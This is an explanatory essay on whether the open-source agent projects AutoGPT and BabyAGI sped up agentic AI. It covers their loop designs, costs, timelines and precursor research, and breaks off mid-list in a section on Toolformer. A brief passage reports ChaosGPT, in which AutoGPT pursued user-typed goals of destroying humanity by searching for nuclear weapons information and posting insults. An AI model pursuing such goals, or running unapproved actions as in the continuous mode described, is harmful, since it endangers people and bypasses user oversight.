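# Did the open-source AI agent projects of 2023 speed up agentic AI?

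## The open agent projects of spring 2023

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that run OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, so that it can work towards a goal without a person typing each instruction. Both appeared within three weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small software company in Edinburgh, wrote AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. By mid-April the programs had imitators, browser versions and a huge following on the code-sharing site GitHub, but also a reputation for not finishing tasks. AI agents have since become a large part of what AI companies build and sell, but these two programs may not have caused that. OpenAI was also connecting ChatGPT to outside services that spring, and researchers had already published papers on similar loops.

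### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes a passage, called the prompt, and returns a continuation, which may be an answer, a plan or computer code. GPT-4 reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Most people used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, where a person writes a message, reads the reply and writes again. Developers could also use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send prompts to OpenAI's servers and receive replies. OpenAI charges API users for the tokens in both the prompt and the reply.

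The model keeps nothing from one API call to the next, so every prompt has to include everything the model should take into account. The prompt and reply together have to fit into the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. For the standard version of GPT-4, that was about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words. This limit is the reason for much of the engineering in the open agent projects and a good part of their trouble.

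Tool use is when a language model calls outside software such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. Since the model only produces text, the prompt lists some commands and the model writes one out in an agreed form. An ordinary program, called the agent scaffold, recognises the command, runs it and pastes the result into the next prompt. The scaffold also stores the model's notes and prompts it again after each step. The model and scaffold together make a language-model agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

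*LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*, an overview Weng (2023) wrote while working at OpenAI, divided an agent system into planning, memory and tool use. In her scheme, short-term memory is whatever is currently in the prompt, and long-term memory is an outside store that the scaffold can search. She described AutoGPT and BabyAGI as proof-of-concept demos. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 survey for software engineers, pointed out that neither project involved training a model or any new machine learning. Both combined a model that anyone with API access could use with existing prompting patterns, and ran the result in a loop.

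### How AutoGPT works

The user first gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Thought Eddies' *Auto-GPT*, a developer's notes on his own attempts, contains a settings file for a "Finance-GPT" whose goals include identifying stocks to buy, drawing up a list of trades and continuously evaluating the portfolio.

The scaffold uses these settings to build a long set of standing instructions for GPT-4. In *Decoding Auto-GPT*, Grootendorst splits them into six parts: the agent's description and goals, its constraints, the commands it can use, its resources, rules for evaluating its own work, and a model of the reply format. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, reproduces the wording. The twenty numbered commands include generating an image, sending a tweet, doing nothing and declaring the task complete. Under the evaluation rules, the model must criticise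 itself constantly and remember that "every command has a cost". It must reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read reliably.

Then the loop begins:

1. The scaffold sends GPT-4 the standing instruction, the recent history and any stored notes that seem relevant.
2. GPT-4 returns its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and exactly one command.
3. The scaffold shows all this to the user, who types "y" to approve the command, "y -N" to approve the next N commands in advance, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model to consider.
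4. Ordinary code carries out the command. The developers have to write that code beforehand for every command on the list, as the newsletter writer sudoapps explains, so the model can only ask for what they have anticipated.
5. The scaffold saves the result, adds it to the history and builds the next prompt.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one such step from a real run. The agent, "VueGPT", was set up to build websites with Vue, a programming framework, and its current project was a to-do list. GPT-4's output included the reasoning that it should start with the newest version of Vue, a plan to check for updates, the entry "None" under criticism, and a request for a Google search on the latest version number.

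The approval step is optional. In continuous mode, as the developers called it, the scaffold runs every command without waiting for approval. They advised against using it in the README (the introductory file) of *Auto-GPT*, since the program might run forever or take actions that its user would not have authorised. On 1 April, in a post that Gizmodo quoted, Richards announced that AutoGPT could now write and execute Python scripts, and claimed that this let it "self-improve". The claim was overstated, because the agent could write new scripts and correct them, but nothing in the loop changed GPT-4 itself.

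### How BabyAGI works

BabyAGI is a to-do list that rewrites itself. Nakajima (2023), in the README of *babyagi*, put the whole program at 140 lines, of which 105 were code. AutoGPT, by Latent Space's count, had about 7,300. The user supplies an objective and a first task, and the script repeats three steps:

1. **Execute.** It takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model along with the objective and relevant earlier results. It stores the answer in Pinecone, a vector database, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can retrieve the ones closest in meaning.
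2. **Create tasks.** It sends the model the objective, the latest result and the current list, and asks for new tasks.
3. **Reorder tasks.** It asks the model to put the list in order of priority, then goes back to the top.

Nakajima called these three functions "agents", though each is just a different prompt to the same model. He described the script as an infinite loop. Every finished task can produce new ones, so the list may never empty. Later versions added a stopping point. One is documented in *BabyAGI*, from the makers of LangChain, a general framework for building on language models. It stops when the list is empty or after a set number of rounds.

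A more serious limit was that the first version of BabyAGI couldn't act on anything. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, published in Fortune, that it did not execute its own responses. It "executed" a task by asking the model to write an answer. LangChain's documentation shows that without tools, BabyAGI produces a sensible list of tasks but no concrete results when it tries to carry them out. By the definition above, the original BabyAGI was barely an agent. Other developers, including LangChain's own team, soon built versions that could search and act on the internet.

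Contemporary accounts disagree on whether the two projects were built on LangChain. Kahn described AutoGPT-style programs as connecting GPT-4 to LangChain and Pinecone, and *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, lists LangChain as part of BabyAGI's standard version. Latent Space said that neither program used it, although BabyAGI had added it and then removed it. Nakajima's README supports Latent Space's account, at least for the core script, because in early April he mentioned combining BabyAGI with LangChain only as one way others might extend it.

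### One small task, and what it cost

Suppose a user wants a one-page report on the market for electric cargo bikes, with the main makers, their prices and a short comparison. The user gives AutoGPT those goals and tells it to save the report to a file and stop. The table shows a run in which nothing goes wrong. It uses OpenAI's spring 2023 prices for the 8,000-token version of GPT-4, which were $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The token counts are assumptions: 1,500 for the standing instruction and goals, and 600 more for history after each turn.

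| Turn | Command from GPT-4 | What the scaffold does | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for cargo-bike makers | Runs the search, stores the links | 1,500 | 250 | $0.060 |
| 2 | Read the first result | Fetches the page, stores a summary | 2,100 | 250 | $0.078 |
| 3 | Read the second result | Same | 2,700 | 250 | $0.096 |
| 4 | Search for prices | Runs the search, stores the results | 3,300 | 250 | $0.114 |
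| 5 | Write the report to a file | Saves the file | 3,900 | 900 | $0.171 |
| 6 | Declare the task complete | Shuts down | 4,500 | 250 | $0.150 |

That comes to about 67 cents, not counting the much cheaper GPT-3.5 model that AutoGPT used for summaries. Most of the money goes on input, because the scaffold resends the accumulated history at every turn. Doubling the number of turns therefore more than doubles the bill until the context window is full.

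Real runs were usually longer. Xiao thought 50 steps was a common average even for a small task. If the same run takes 50 steps, with the input growing to a maximum of 7,500 tokens, it costs about $11. Xiao estimated $14.40 because he assumed that every step filled the whole window, with 6,400 tokens in and 1,600 out, which gives $0.288 a step. His figure is best read as an upper limit, since the reply he printed is much shorter than 1,600 tokens. Still, the two estimates are close enough to show that the number of steps affected the cost far more than the size of any one step.

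BabyAGI would have handled the cargo bikes differently. Its first task might be to draw up a research plan, and its second to identify the leading makers. In the original version, the model would answer the second from its training data, most of which ended in September 2021, so any prices in the report would have been at least eighteen months old or made up. The script would then prompt the model to suggest follow-up tasks and reorder them, and would carry on until the user stopped it. Each task needs three calls to the model, which would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4 prices if each call used 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

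### Dates

Sources disagree on when BabyAGI appeared, mostly because they are dating different things. Nakajima's README traces the program to a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent" that he shared on Twitter on 28 March 2023, and calls BabyAGI a pared-down version of it. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder, a trend known as HustleGPT, and wanted to automate the whole process. A friend came up with the name after seeing his post. Latent Space dates the public code to 2 April, while Ecosyste.ms' *yoheinakajima/babyagi*, an entry in an index of open-source software, records that the repository was created on 3 April at 00:40 Universal Time. The two dates agree, because it was still 2 April in Seattle.

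Richards put AutoGPT's code on GitHub on 30 March, according to Kahn, three days before Nakajima released his. It is less clear who showed the idea first. A post from Richards's company on 30 March, reproduced by the newsletter writer Soter, called a video the "latest demo", so Richards had presumably shown earlier versions. Those may have come before or after Nakajima's post of 28 March. Latent Space described the projects as independently developed, and with dates this close, neither seems likely to be a copy of the other.

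| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 23 March | OpenAI announces plugins, which let ChatGPT call approved outside services |
| 28 March | Nakajima shares his Task-Driven Autonomous Agent on Twitter |
| 30 March | Richards publishes AutoGPT |
| 1 April | AutoGPT gains the ability to run code |
| 2 April | Nakajima publishes BabyAGI's code (3 April, Universal Time) |
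| By 10 April | News outlets report on ChaosGPT |
| By mid-April | AgentGPT offers a similar agent in a web browser |
| 13 June | OpenAI releases function calling, through which a model returns a structured request to run a developer's function |

AgentGPT mattered mainly because it made agents easier to try. AutoGPT users had to install Python software, edit a settings file and open a paid OpenAI account. New Atlas' *The insane promise* recommended AgentGPT to readers who wanted to try an agent without coding.

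ChaosGPT was a stunt in which someone gave AutoGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos, controlling people through manipulation and attaining immortality. It searched the web for information on nuclear weapons and posted insults about humankind on Twitter, but did no further harm. The stunt showed that the scaffold would pursue whatever goals a user typed in, and that someone would type in destructive ones within days. Any restraint had to come from the underlying model, which did sometimes refuse. Latent Space noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had commented approvingly on a BabyAGI run that declined to turn the world into paperclips.

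### What users found in 2023

The reports from those first weeks are anecdotes and hands-on reviews, and all of them concern the spring 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Nobody was measuring success rates, but the reports agree strikingly well.

The most common complaint was that agents got stuck in loops. Xiao collected posts from users whose agents were still looping after a whole night. One user had let AutoGPT run for hours and found that it "never completes a task", because it always found more research to do. Chatterjee reported the same complaint from developers in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, but some of her points match Xiao's so closely that the two articles probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

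Developers usually blamed memory. Once a run outgrows the context window, earlier steps drop out of the prompt, and unless the scaffold retrieves them, nothing shows the model that it has already made a particular search. Xiao put more weight on the short list of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a large problem into smaller ones. He also thought the vector databases were overkill. A run seldom got past a few thousand steps, and a plain search through that many notes takes under a second, compared with roughly ten seconds for each call to GPT-4. Some of the goals can't have helped either, because they had no end point. The Finance-GPT above, for example, had instructions to evaluate a portfolio "continuously".

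Users also complained that agents got distracted, dropping the main goal for a side question or leaving work half done. To explain why this might happen, Latent Space quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that GPT models are unaware of their own limits, including the finite context window, and that an unlucky sample can send them "off the rails". An agent running in a loop puts the error into its next prompt as if it were a fact, without the correction a user would make in a chat.

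The same goes for invented information. sudoapps found that GPT-3.5 mostly kept to the required reply format but occasionally made things up. When Will Knight of Wired gave AutoGPT the simple task of finding a public figure's email address, it didn't come up with the right one.

Cost was another problem. AutoGPT's developers listed "quite expensive to run" among its limitations and told users to set spending caps. Kahn reported that Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered accidental charges the most immediate risk of these programs. Xiao criticized AutoGPT for having no way to save a successful chain of actions as a reusable procedure, so a user who had paid $14.40 to find a Christmas recipe would pay $14.40 again to find one for Thanksgiving.

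As a result, the programs finished little work. Avram Piltch, who tried both for Tom's Hardware in April 2023, could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". AutoGPT's developers cautioned in their README that it might not perform well in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

Other reports were more positive. Kahn mentions people using BabyAGI to look for sales prospects, and others using AutoGPT to research products, prepare podcasts and write and debug software. Much of this evidence consisted of videos that enthusiasts posted of their own runs, so it leans towards successes, and GPT-4 could do research for a podcast in an ordinary chat with a little more typing. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* describes a more interesting software case, a coding agent inspired by BabyAGI that Adam Cohen Hillel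 and his brother built in an evening in early April. The user writes tests for the software, and the agent keeps rewriting the code until it passes them. According to Gizmodo, such uses took a lot of handholding and trial and error. But the tests provided a check from outside the model on whether the work was finished, which the cargo-bike report lacks.

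## What acceleration means here, and three answers

The open agent projects could have made later agents arrive sooner even if they completed very little work themselves. A developer who never got a usable report out of AutoGPT might have founded a company that built something better. But every agent product of 2024 and 2025 might also have come out on the same day if Richards and Nakajima had not released their code. These possibilities differ only in when good agents arrived, so the later success of agents doesn't settle which one is true.

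### Comparing dates

Take an outcome Y, such as the total that investors have put into agent companies, and a level of it, such as $1 billion. Call the date on which Y really reached that level T, and the date on which it would have got there without the open agent projects T₀. The counterfactual acceleration of Y at that level is

A = T₀ − T

If A is 60 days, the projects brought that level forward by two months. If A is zero, they made no difference, and if A is negative, they delayed it. Nobody can observe T₀, so any value of A is an estimate based on what else was happening at the time.

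The argument that "somebody else would have done it" therefore shows that T₀ exists, but not that T₀ is close to T. Philosophers who study long-run effects use a related measure called contingency. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) ask how much of the value of a lasting state of affairs comes from the event that began it. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* describes contingency more simply, as the share of the world's time in that state that would have been lost without the event. If useful agents last for thirty years and the projects brought them forward by three months, the share is under 1%. But the acceleration is still three months, which may matter a lot to anyone who hoped to use that time to prepare.

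A can be large for one outcome and tiny for another. One striking video can shift public awareness within days. Developers take weeks or months to change what they work on, and investors also need time to find companies and agree terms. The performance of the best agent probably responds slowest, because it depends heavily on the underlying model, and laboratories plan and train new models over many months.

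Most of the evidence consists of amounts (dollars, people, GitHub stars), not dates. Dividing an extra amount by the rate at which the total was growing gives a rough estimate of the time saved. If a total grows by $100 million a month, an extra $50 million saves half a month. If it grows by $500 million a month, the same $50 million saves three days. AI investment was growing quickly in 2023, so even large sums may have saved little time.

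An argument about ChatGPT shows how a large effect on investment can convert into a small effect on capabilities. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on the use of human ratings to train models, one participant guessed that ChatGPT's release had been equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Someone replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because people underestimated language models, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out three and a half months later. On that view, ChatGPT brought public awareness forward by at most about that long, and the effect had faded to zero by the spring. The person who replied was later willing to accept $10 billion as an addition of 2–5% to total investment, but guessed that this would bring artificial general intelligence forward by only one or two weeks. These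 figures are guesses from an online discussion, and they are useful mainly as an example of how to convert money into time.

The same fading could apply to agents. If OpenAI's function calling, released on 13 June 2023, would have interested developers in agents as much as AutoGPT did, then the projects brought that interest forward by at most 75 days, counting from the release of AutoGPT's code. Some effects would last longer, since a company founded in May wouldn't dissolve in June just because others had caught up. Other effects might reverse. If early enthusiasts used up the easy improvements, later progress would be slower than it otherwise would have been, which would cancel part of the gain.

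### What exactly to imagine away

"Without the open agent projects" can mean at least three things, and they give very different values of A.

The narrowest scenario removes only AutoGPT. Nakajima still shares his agent on 28 March and publishes BabyAGI a few days later. Kahn attributed BabyAGI's popularity partly to its simple code and whimsical name, which it would have had without AutoGPT. Imitators would presumably have copied BabyAGI instead. The wave might have been smaller, because AutoGPT was the more popular of the two, but it very likely would still have happened. AutoGPT alone therefore probably did little to speed up any of the outcomes.

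A wider scenario allows people to write such programs but has none of them go viral. GPT-4, ChatGPT plugins, LangChain, the academic papers and the idea of running a model in a loop all remain. Nearly two weeks before AutoGPT's code appeared, *17th March 2023*, an entry on Willison's widely read programming blog (Willison, 2023), pointed readers to an article by Matt Webb on how easy and effective such a loop was with LangChain. Most of the disagreement about the spring of 2023 concerns this scenario, because it removes only the attention the programs received.

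It also requires a difficult choice about what to hold fixed. OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March, before AutoGPT's code was released, so we can reasonably assume they would have existed anyway. Function calling came ten weeks after AutoGPT. Anyone who keeps it on its actual date is assuming that OpenAI wasn't responding to the open projects, which is part of the dispute.

The widest scenario also removes open frameworks such as LangChain. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a technical piece from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes AutoGPT as one particular agent and LangChain as a framework that let developers build many kinds, including versions of AutoGPT and BabyAGI and direct implementations of research designs. Removing LangChain would probably have delayed much ordinary development work. But neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI needed LangChain, which is older than both. People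 who say that open source sped up agents may be thinking of the frameworks, and they could be right even if AutoGPT changed nothing.

### An invented example

Every figure below is made up. The example compares what happened with a world in which no autonomous agent project goes viral.

| Outcome and level | With the projects | Without them | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of software developers have heard of agents | 1 May 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 184 days |
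| 80% of software developers have heard of agents | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | 14 days |
| 5,000 developers work on agents full-time | 1 September 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 75 days |
| Investors have put $1 billion into agent companies | 1 December 2023 | 10 January 2024 | 40 days |
| The best agent completes 20 of 100 test tasks | 1 June 2024 | 7 June 2024 | 6 days |

With the open-source projects, awareness reaches 40% six months earlier but 80% only two weeks earlier, because by 2024 better products are raising awareness with or without them. If the best agent's score is rising by 1.5 points a month, mostly because of better models, and the extra developers find scaffold improvements worth 0.3 points, then capability arrives 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2 months earlier, or about six days.

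That calculation assumes smooth progress. Suppose instead that progress comes in jumps, and that a new model released on 1 June 2024 lifts the best score from 15 to 25 overnight. With the extra scaffold work, the score goes from 15.3 to 25.3. The best agent passes 20 on 1 June with or without the scaffold work, so the acceleration at that level is zero. The scaffold work still makes the agent slightly better on every day of the comparison.

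If the excitement of 2023 had persuaded a laboratory to begin training that model two months early, the agent would pass 20 two months sooner, even if no outside developer had improved a scaffold. So the projects could have affected capability most by changing the laboratories' decisions, and much of the case for or against the projects depends on whether those decisions changed.

### The case that almost nothing changed

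Harrison Chase, the co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, comes close to this view. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, he said that running a language model in a loop had always been the idea behind agents, and that AutoGPT was "basically this". He said it failed because neither the models nor the scaffolds were good enough. He did not estimate what would have happened without AutoGPT, but his account includes several of the view's premises.

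The idea was easy to build. Sequoia Capital described agents as "pretty straightforward under the hood", and BabyAGI's short script supports that description. When one person can build an idea in a few evenings, somebody usually does so before long.

Two people, in Edinburgh and Seattle, also came up with the loop within days of each other, and others had built similar loops earlier. These discoveries had a common cause. Willison noted Webb's observation that a recent 90% price cut for the ChatGPT model had made this way of using it far more economical, and GPT-4 arrived the same month. When changes like these reach thousands of programmers at once, we should expect several to make the same discovery, and removing any one of them makes little difference.

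The loop didn't become useful until models improved. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that most people had abandoned both programs by the end of 2023 because GPT-4 wasn't capable enough. Reliable agents began to appear in the second half of 2024. StackBlitz tried to build an app-writing tool in early 2024 but found the available models too inaccurate. It tested newer models in the middle of the year and then built the product, Bolt.new. If StackBlitz's experience was typical, years of enthusiasm for loops would have produced no reliable agents until models improved.

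Chase doubts that the enthusiasts could have used the wait to improve their scaffolds. In VentureBeat's *LangChain's CEO argues that better models alone won't get your AI agent*, he said that developers could not really improve a scaffold for long-running work while no model could run in one. The agent failed whichever scaffold they tried, so they had nothing to learn from.

Even if all this is true, the conclusion holds only if the better models were coming anyway. Understanding AI credits them largely to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error to which laboratories gave a growing share of their training budgets in 2024. If a laboratory did that earlier because AutoGPT had revealed a demand for agents, then the projects mattered, however badly they worked. The article also gives a motive that didn't depend on AutoGPT. Reinforcement learning helped models reason through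 long problems, and software could automatically check their answers in mathematics and programming. That makes it plausible that the models were coming anyway, but the article doesn't document why any laboratory made its decisions.

### The case that the projects brought agents forward

Latent Space made the most confident case at the time that the projects mattered. It called autonomous agents the fifth "killer app" of generative AI, after writing tools, image generators, assistants for knowledge workers and chatbots, and expected platforms and fleets of agents to follow. Applied to acceleration, the argument would be that the projects drew attention to agents, which brought in people and money, and that the newcomers and the pressure they put on laboratories led to better agents sooner.

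The first link is stronger than the ease of the idea would suggest. In *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, Chase recalled that LangChain had contained a class for autonomous agents, which anyone could have used, from its early days. Yet according to Latent Space, AutoGPT became far more popular than LangChain, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and every other open-source AI project. Chase said that AutoGPT "was definitely the start" of the agent hype cycle. So having a loop available had not been enough to make people care about it. If nothing else was about to do that, T₀ for awareness could be many months after T.

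The attention quickly led people to build new tools. Within two weeks, Latent Space counted extensions, clones, visual toolkits and programs to manage several agents, with uses that included market research and reviews of scientific literature. Silen Naihin, who led research and development at AutoGPT, argued in an October talk, MLOps Community's *The Truth About AI Agents* (2023), that creativity had replaced a research pedigree as the barrier to making an impact. His own team was working on benchmarks, safety monitoring and a standard protocol for agents, which could stay useful long after people had stopped running AutoGPT.

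The newcomers could have sped up capability directly only if scaffolds matter, and the people most worried about agents thought they might. *The Agency Overhang*, an April 2023 essay on AI safety, argued that GPT-4 had considerable latent planning ability that a scaffold could bring out. It also pointed out that developers were designing scaffolds to accept any model. A scaffold written for GPT-4 in 2023 could therefore be ready on the day a better model came out, which is the best reply to the claim that everyone was simply waiting. The essay presented this as a reason for alarm. It opposed any rush to build agents and called on laboratories to stop training more powerful models and to avoid tuning them for scaffolds like AutoGPT.

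The evidence that the projects sped up agentic AI through investment and competitive pressure is the weakest so far. Kahn quoted Nathan Benaich, a London investor in AI companies, who saw "an exciting opportunity" in autonomous agents. He also suggested that free programs could threaten two well-funded start-ups working on AI assistants, Adept and Inflection. But such a threat can drive investors away as easily as it can make the companies work faster. Only about two weeks after AutoGPT's release, Adept had already raised $415 million and Inflection $225 million, so investors had been funding something like agents before the viral programs appeared. The programs may still have affected later investment, but a rising total after April 2023 is not enough to show that they did.

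This case would be convincing if there were evidence that a large laboratory made a decision earlier, or differently, because of the open agent projects. Latent Space reports that Andrej Karpathy called AutoGPT-style programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", which shows that leading researchers had noticed them, but not that they changed their plans.

### The case that the effect was brief or negative

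Some people think the excitement was short-lived. In the 2024 interview, Chase said the hype came in the spring and summer of 2023, followed by a lull from late summer until the start of 2024, when more realistic products began to appear. He mentioned the coding agent Devin and customer-service agents at the payments company Klarna. On this account, interest in agents accelerated briefly and had largely faded before they became useful.

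A negative effect is a stronger claim, and no named writer appears to hold it, so it is better treated as a hypothesis. For A to be below zero, the projects must have drawn effort away from something better, or disappointed people so badly that they returned to agents later than they would otherwise have started.

There is some support for the first possibility. Chase told Sequoia Capital that AutoGPT's design was too general and unconstrained for businesses, which wanted agents to do specific jobs under many rules. Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* makes the same argument in hindsight. MLOps Community's summary of Naihin's talk says that agents "suck right now" and describes thousands of proposed code changes that the project had no way to test. Without testing, even thousands of contributions may produce no progress, because nobody can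 tell which ones to keep.

But wasted effort causes a delay only if the same people would otherwise have done something more useful for agents, and many of them probably wouldn't have. Nakajima, for example, was an investor who was new to GitHub, and he would not otherwise have spent his evenings building a reliable customer-service agent.

The claim that the design was wrong also looks weaker now. In 2024, Chase expected models to improve at planning, but doubted that they would improve enough for a plain loop to be the best approach. About eighteen months later, he told Sequoia Capital that this loop was the core of three successful agent products, Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus, which were also much better at managing what the model sees at each step. VentureBeat likewise reports his view that AutoGPT had the same architecture as today's top agents. So AutoGPT's developers seem to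 have tried a workable design too early. Being early can still waste time, but it gives less reason to think that the projects pointed the field in the wrong direction.

Disappointment might have done more harm. Before *Agents on the Brain* was published, Sequoia Capital had tried building agents for tasks such as travel planning and found that they often struggled to carry out their own sub-tasks. That experience might well have made an investor slow to back the next agent company. But a lull in interest is poor evidence of such harm, because the projects had created the peak from which interest fell. It may have fallen only to the level it would have been at without them, or somewhat above it. Showing a real setback would require finding investors or developers who gave up on agents because of AutoGPT and stayed away after the models had improved.

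### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Someone who points to millions of newly interested people and someone who points to the same release date for a better model can both be right. What remains depends on facts that evidence can at least partly settle:

1. **How soon would another agent loop have caught on?** Frequent earlier inventions make it likely that the idea would have survived without these two projects. They don't by themselves show that another version would have found a mass audience.
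2. **Did OpenAI change its plans?** If the work on plugins and function calling was well under way before April 2023, pressure from AutoGPT explains little of it. An altered schedule or design would support the view that the projects brought agents forward.
3. **Did models or scaffolds hold agents back?** Borretti, a programmer, was left with several explanations for the failure of agents in Borretti, in *Thoughts on LLM Agents*: the models might be one generation too weak, or general designs might be doomed. If the same scaffold fails with an old model and works with a new one, the weak model was the problem, and tinkering in 2023 could not have moved the date much.
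4. **Was the money new, and did it arrive earlier?** A company that would have raised the same sum a few months later counts for a few months. One that merely added "agent" to its pitch may count for nothing.
5. **Did the people who came in 2023 stay?** Tools, tests and experienced developers that remained in use when better models arrived would mean that the effect lasted. If most of the newcomers left and others later started again from scratch, it was brief, and it was negative only if their bad experience kept them or their backers away.

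## Research on tool use and independent inventions of the agent loop

Researchers had been connecting language models to outside software for more than a year when Richards published AutoGPT. OpenAI's WebGPT was already searching the web to answer questions in 2021. MRKL, ReAct and Toolformer, three papers published between May 2022 and February 2023, then described much of what an agent needs. Several more groups published agent systems in March and early April 2023, too soon to have built them in response to AutoGPT. So the agent loop would almost certainly have existed without the open agent projects, though it's much less clear how soon anyone outside the field would have noticed it.

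### MRKL: sending a request to the right tool

In *MRKL Systems* (May 2022), Karpas, Abend and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs proposed a way around some weaknesses of language models. A model has no access to today's exchange rate or a company's client list, and it makes mistakes in arithmetic. The researchers proposed adding a set of modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or another language model. A router, which was a small neural network, would pass each request to the most suitable module. If none was suitable, the request would go to the large general-purpose model.

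The hard part was extracting the right numbers from a sentence and passing them to the calculator. Karpas and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this using only single-digit problems, then tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. It got every addition right, and at least 98% of the multiplications at every length. GPT-3, which did its own arithmetic, fell from 80% accuracy on three-digit addition to 9% on five-digit addition. Extraction was still fragile. A model trained on problems written in digits scored only 16% on the same kind of problem with the numbers written as words.

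MRKL could pass one module's output to another, but the paper describes no step where the system reconsiders its plan based on a result.

### ReAct: thought, action, observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting", supplied that step by having a model alternate between the two. Researchers had previously studied them mostly separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it can't check any of its facts. Other systems had models choose actions without writing down any reasoning.

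In ReAct's notation, an agent at step t chooses its next action from a set A based on the context cₜ, which contains every observation and action so far. ReAct expands that set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), which affects what the model writes next.

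For questions about facts, the model could take three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, *lookup* found the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and *finish* submitted an answer. The trace below, slightly shortened, answers a question about the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. The researchers wrote it by hand as one of six examples for the prompt, so it shows how the loop should go rather than what a model actually did.

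| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | The text doesn't mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to two different regions |
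| 4 | The American one is needed | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | None |

The third search returns an ambiguous result, which the model handles in its fourth thought. A fixed script would have needed a rule for that case in advance.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of tasks completed correctly. The ALFWorld figures for the two prompting methods come from the best of six prompts.

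| Test | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct | System trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER: checking factual claims | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text game | 45 | not tested | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop: buying a product that meets a description | 30.1 | not tested | 40.0 | 29.1 |

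ReAct's advantage was large in the game and the shop, where the agent had to keep track of what it had done. Human experts succeeded at 59.6% of the shop tasks. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone, and all the prompting methods did far worse than specially trained systems.

Yao and colleagues checked a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers by hand and found that 47% came from faulty reasoning. The model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop, a problem AutoGPT's users would later complain about. The researchers limited this looping by stopping each HotpotQA run after seven steps, having found that more steps did not help.

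PaLM was not open to the public, but the paper's March 2023 revision also includes results for GPT-3, which anyone could use through OpenAI's API. GPT-3 completed 78.4% of tasks in the household game, compared with 70.9% for PaLM. The researchers also released their GPT-3 code, so developers could get a working loop without waiting for AutoGPT.

The ReAct paper credits Inner Monologue, a 2022 robotics system, as the first to feed the results of a language model's actions back to it in this way. When ReAct was limited to thoughts like Inner Monologue's, its best score in the household game fell from 71% to 53%.

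A later paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. It found that performance in tasks like ALFWorld depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that the interleaved thoughts contributed little. Changes as small as using synonyms could hurt performance. If these findings are right, AutoGPT had adopted the part of ReAct that mattered least, the interleaved thoughts. Its standing instruction contained no worked example of a task like the user's, and could hardly have included one because the user might ask for anything.

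### Toolformer: training a model to call tools

ReAct changed only the prompt. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, changed the model. The team, mostly at Meta, wanted a model to learn when a tool would help without thousands of human demonstrations, so they had it produce its own training data:

1. The model reads ordinary text and, guided by a few examples, suggests places where it could call a tool. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, it might insert a calculator call for 400 ÷ 1,400 just before the percentage.
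2. Ordinary code runs every suggested call.
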